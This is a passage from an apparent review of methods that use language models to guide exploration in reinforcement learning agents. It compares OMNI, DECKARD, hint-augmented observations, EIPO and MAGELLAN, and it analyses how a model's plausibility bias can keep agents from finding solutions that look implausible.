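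The same combination might have helped with ELLM's missing wood pickaxe. Du and colleagues report that ELLM agents typically learned to place a crafting table, so a novelty bonus would only have had to lead them from the table to a pickaxe. But the bonus would fade as pickaxes became familiar, and the agent could then stop making them unless some other reward depended on having one.

Sancaktar and colleagues also found that their agents partly reinforced the habits in the recordings GPT-4 had judged. They suggest having the model judge new recordings from the trained agent, which might lead to more complex behaviour with each round.

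### Telling the model more

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 a list of tasks that the agent already did well and asked which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. A program then chose tasks for the agent to practise, favouring those with high learning progress, where the agent's success rate had recently changed. It multiplied a task's weight by 0.001 if GPT-3 had labelled it boring.

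Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, with the need to survive removed. They mixed 15 useful tasks with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting a larger number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the useful and repetitive tasks all showed equal learning progress and the hard tasks showed none, the repetitive tasks would take up 86% of practice without the language model and 0.6% with it. They report that combining learning progress with the language model worked better than choosing tasks uniformly or by learning progress alone.

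A useful task that the model wrongly considered boring would still have about a one in 14,000 chance of being chosen each time the program picked a task, whereas a goal omitted in ELLM would have none. The task would have that chance only because the researchers had put it on the list. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can filter out repetition, but it doesn't test whether a model that knew the agent's achievements would have proposed a wood pickaxe unprompted.

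*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) removes the fixed list. A language model writes new tasks as code, and a second query checks whether each one is interesting compared with the most similar tasks in an archive. This could stop a model from returning to the same idea, as GPT-4o did with the kalimba in section 8. But the check applies only to tasks the model has written, so it can't add kinds of tasks that the model never writes.

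In their 2024 follow-up, Klissarov and colleagues tried to replace Motif's episodic count with a change to the prompt. They showed the language model two sequences of observations instead of two single observations and asked it to avoid repetitive sequences. On NetHack this worked about as well as the count when the language model kept judging new behaviour during training and the reward model took earlier observations into account. If either condition was missing, performance was poor.

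The evidence on whether giving the language model domain knowledge helps is mixed. Sancaktar and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks and a drawer. In one version they described the scene to GPT-4, and in another GPT-4 wrote its own description from an image. Over three seeds, the arm handled the objects about as often in both. But in Crafter, prompts that explained the rules seem to have helped (section 3), probably because the game has its own recipes, whereas objects like a drawer work as anyone would expect.

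### Correcting the model with experience

An agent can also check the language model's knowledge against the game. In DECKARD, a system for Minecraft from *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), a language model first predicts the crafting tree, which shows the items needed to make each item. The agent uses this prediction to decide what to try next and corrects it based on what happens in the game. For example, the model wrongly predicted that the agent could collect glass without tools or crafting. The agent discovered the error, crafted glass and added the correct recipe to the tree.

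DECKARD spent less time on dead ends in the tree than VPT, an agent pretrained on videos of people playing. But a version without the language model's guidance succeeded just as often at making a particular item, so the guidance apparently helped only with discovering what could be made.

This kind of correction happens only if the agent tries to make the item. The agent tested the claim about glass because the model had listed glass as within reach. If the model leaves an item out of the tree, an agent that follows its guidance closely might not try to make it.

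Klissarov and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision-language model that provided rewards for a robot task, in which an arm has to sweep an object into a hole. Before fine-tuning, agents trained on the model's rewards succeeded only 15% of the time, and the model was bad at predicting correct descriptions of the images. Fine-tuning it on about 100 images with captions written by GPT-4o was enough to improve the agents' success considerably, and the model lost little of its general ability.

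These examples changed how well the model described a scene, but they contained no information about which outcomes to prefer. They could correct a model that misdescribes what happened, for example by omitting that the object is in the hole. A model that describes the scene correctly but still rates the necessary step as senseless would need different data.

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) uses the agent's own experience instead of a larger model's captions. The agent is a language model that plays small grid games such as Sokoban. During ordinary reinforcement learning, its chance of solving a game at least once in several attempts fell, a sign that its attempts had become too similar. Training the model first to describe the state of the game and predict the result of each move restored the variety and gave better results than ordinary training across four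 families of models. The experiments don't establish why predicting moves helps.

### Advice the agent can ignore

The methods so far still let the language model influence the agent's reward or its choice of tasks. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, give its recommendation to the agent as part of the observation:

$o' = \{o, h, h_{\text{avail}}\} .$

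Here $o$ is the ordinary observation, $h$ is the recommended action, and $h_{\text{avail}}$ is 1 when a hint is available and 0 otherwise. The agent trains with PPO on the task reward alone, so the hints can't change which behaviour is best for the task.

They tested this on three tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world, with a hint every five steps. For comparison, they also trained agents with perfect hints from a planning program:

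| Task | Success without hints | With the language model's hints | With perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The hints made learning about nine times faster on the easiest task. On the hardest task, they raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, but giving a hint every ten steps raised it by less than two. The results were less encouraging on the door task, where the language model's advice added less than one point, compared with 22 for perfect advice.

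Jain and Grossmann argue that agents learn to follow good hints and ignore bad ones. The results are compatible with this, but agents that trusted every hint might have done about as well, because most hints were good. In a sample of 30 hints, 73% recommended the best action, which is consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 86%. Giving agents deliberately bad advice would have tested the claim more directly, but the main experiments didn't do this.

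Keeping the advice out of the reward also has a drawback, because an untrained agent has no reason to follow a hint until doing so has led to a reward. The agents in BabyAI sometimes succeeded by chance, so they could learn how useful the hints were. In the NetHack task of reaching the third dungeon level, agents with only the task reward never succeeded, and hints alone would probably not have helped.

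In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*, Merler, Bonetta and Magnini let the agent defer to a vision-language model only when it is unsure which action to take, as measured by the entropy of its action probabilities. This can help before the first reward, because the model directly influences what the agent does. But a new agent is unsure almost everywhere, so it would rely on the model most when it most needs to try different things.

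### Letting the task reward decide

A further approach keeps the added reward but limits its influence. The simplest version reduces its weight to zero over the course of training. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, developed a method called EIPO that adjusts the balance automatically. It trains two policies, one on the task reward alone and one on both rewards. The second policy maximises

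$(1+\alpha) \, r_t^{\text{task}} + r_t^{\text{int}} ,$

and $\alpha$ depends on how the two policies compare. When the policy trained on both rewards earns less task reward than the other, $\alpha$ rises and the task reward counts for more. When it earns more, the added reward is evidently helping, and $\alpha$ falls.

They tested EIPO with RND on 61 Atari games and estimated how likely a run with one method was to beat a run with another:

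| Comparison | Probability that the first method wins |
|---|---|
| RND with a fixed weight against the task reward alone | 0.49 |
| EIPO against the task reward alone | 0.65 |
| EIPO against RND with a decaying weight | 0.59 |

A fixed bonus therefore helped about as often as it hurt. A decaying weight did better than a fixed one, and EIPO did better still, perhaps because no single schedule suits every game. In Carnival, EIPO's agent improved late in training, as $\alpha$ fell and the novelty bonus gained influence. EIPO also did at least as well as RND on the games where RND helps, though the results there varied greatly between games. With a different novelty bonus, EIPO's gains were less consistent, so they may not carry over to a language model's reward, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

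When a language model supplies the reward, EIPO should correct the agent's objective once the agent has found the task reward. If opening doors and killing monsters kept the agent from the stairs, $\alpha$ would rise until reaching the stairs mattered more. Before the first success, however, both policies earn zero task reward, so $\alpha$ has no difference to respond to, and the language model's reward continues to determine where the agent explores.

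If the weight on the language model's reward decays to zero before the agent's first success, the agent has no reward left to learn from and is left with the behavior it has already learned.

For teams of agents with a sparse shared reward, *LLM-ALSO* (2026) lets the language model propose only potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged (section 6). The model revises its proposals using evidence of how training is going, but the revisions depend on it identifying from that evidence what has gone wrong.

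### Practising whatever improves

Learning progress can also guide the choice of goals without a judgement of what is interesting. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, train a language model to estimate the agent's chance of reaching each goal. Write $C_{\text{now}}(g)$ for the current estimate and $C_{\text{before}}(g)$ for an earlier one. The agent then practises goals in proportion to

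$|C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{before}}(g)| .$

If the estimate for a goal has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, the goal gets a weight of 0.2. A goal the agent has mastered and one it never reaches both get a weight near zero. A goal the agent is forgetting how to reach also gets more practice, because the weight depends on the size of the change, not its direction.

The test environment was Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants and feeds animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only about 25 (0.1%) involved raising a carnivore. Among the methods that were not given goal categories by an expert, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category, over eight seeds. A method that was given these categories learned faster, partly because they put all the impossible goals in one group, which it could easily avoid.

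The estimates generalise between goals that the model treats as similar. This saves a lot of practice, but it can also lead the agent to neglect achievable goals again. At the end of one run, the model had placed a few achievable carnivore goals among the impossible ones. Gaven and colleagues guard against such errors by choosing some goals at random, starting at 100% of choices and falling to 20%. Even at 20%, a run of 500,000 episodes would include 100,000 random choices, an average of four per goal.

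This works for an ordinary goal that the language model omitted only if the goal is on the list, but the list can be very long. A program could list every combination of verb and noun in Crafter, including making a wood pickaxe, without any suggestion from a language model. The agent would still have to make its first pickaxe without help from learning progress, which is zero until then.

### When the solution looks wrong

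None of these experiments used a task whose solution looks implausible even to someone who knows the rules. The five-choice example from section 6 gives some idea of what would happen. Suppose the biased agent, which takes the plausible option 95% of the time, now spends 10% of its exploration acting at random, either by making single choices at random or by making whole attempts at random:

| How the agent explores | Success if all five correct options look plausible | Success if all five look implausible |
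|---|---|---|
| Always with the bias | 77% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 10% of single choices at random | 61% | 1 in 129,000 |
| 10% of whole attempts at random | 70% | 1 in 320 |

Making some attempts entirely random works better in both cases, because it leaves the other attempts undisturbed and lets the agent make several odd choices in a row. Purely random attempts would rarely make progress in a game as large as NetHack, but the same reasons support setting aside whole episodes in which the agent explores for novelty with the language model's reward switched off.

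SENSEI's bonus has a weakness here because it gives novelty the least weight in places that the model rates as uninteresting. An unusual step next to a key or a chest would get a large bonus, but a route that began with a long walk through empty rooms would get a small one, and the interest score would keep drawing the agent back.

Adding domain knowledge to the prompt helps if someone has already written the solution down. In NetHack, for example, covering the eyes with a towel makes sense once the prompt explains what Medusa's gaze does. Knowledge of the rules is less help in finding a strategy that nobody has described, and a list of past achievements would probably lead the model to suggest the next sensible step. Fine-tuning on the agent's own experience could change how the model rates an odd step, but only after the agent had tried it and the data showed that it led to something useful.

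Including advice in the observation would do no harm in the five-choice example. The agent would start with a one in 32 chance of success, the same as a random agent, and after some successes it could learn to do the opposite of every hint. In a larger game, the advice would not help the agent find its first success.

EIPO and learning progress would both help after the agent's first success. EIPO would stop the language model's reward from pulling the agent away from what it had found. Learning progress would make the agent practise the goal more, even if the goal looked strange, because the formula doesn't measure whether a goal is sensible.

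Two tasks could test these predictions. Both would have the same map, actions and solution length, and the language model would receive accurate rules. In one task the reward would be behind a locked door, and in the other it would be in a dead end that opens only after the agent throws away the key. An agent exploring at random should do equally well on both. For any other method, the gap between the two success rates would measure how much plausibility bias remained.
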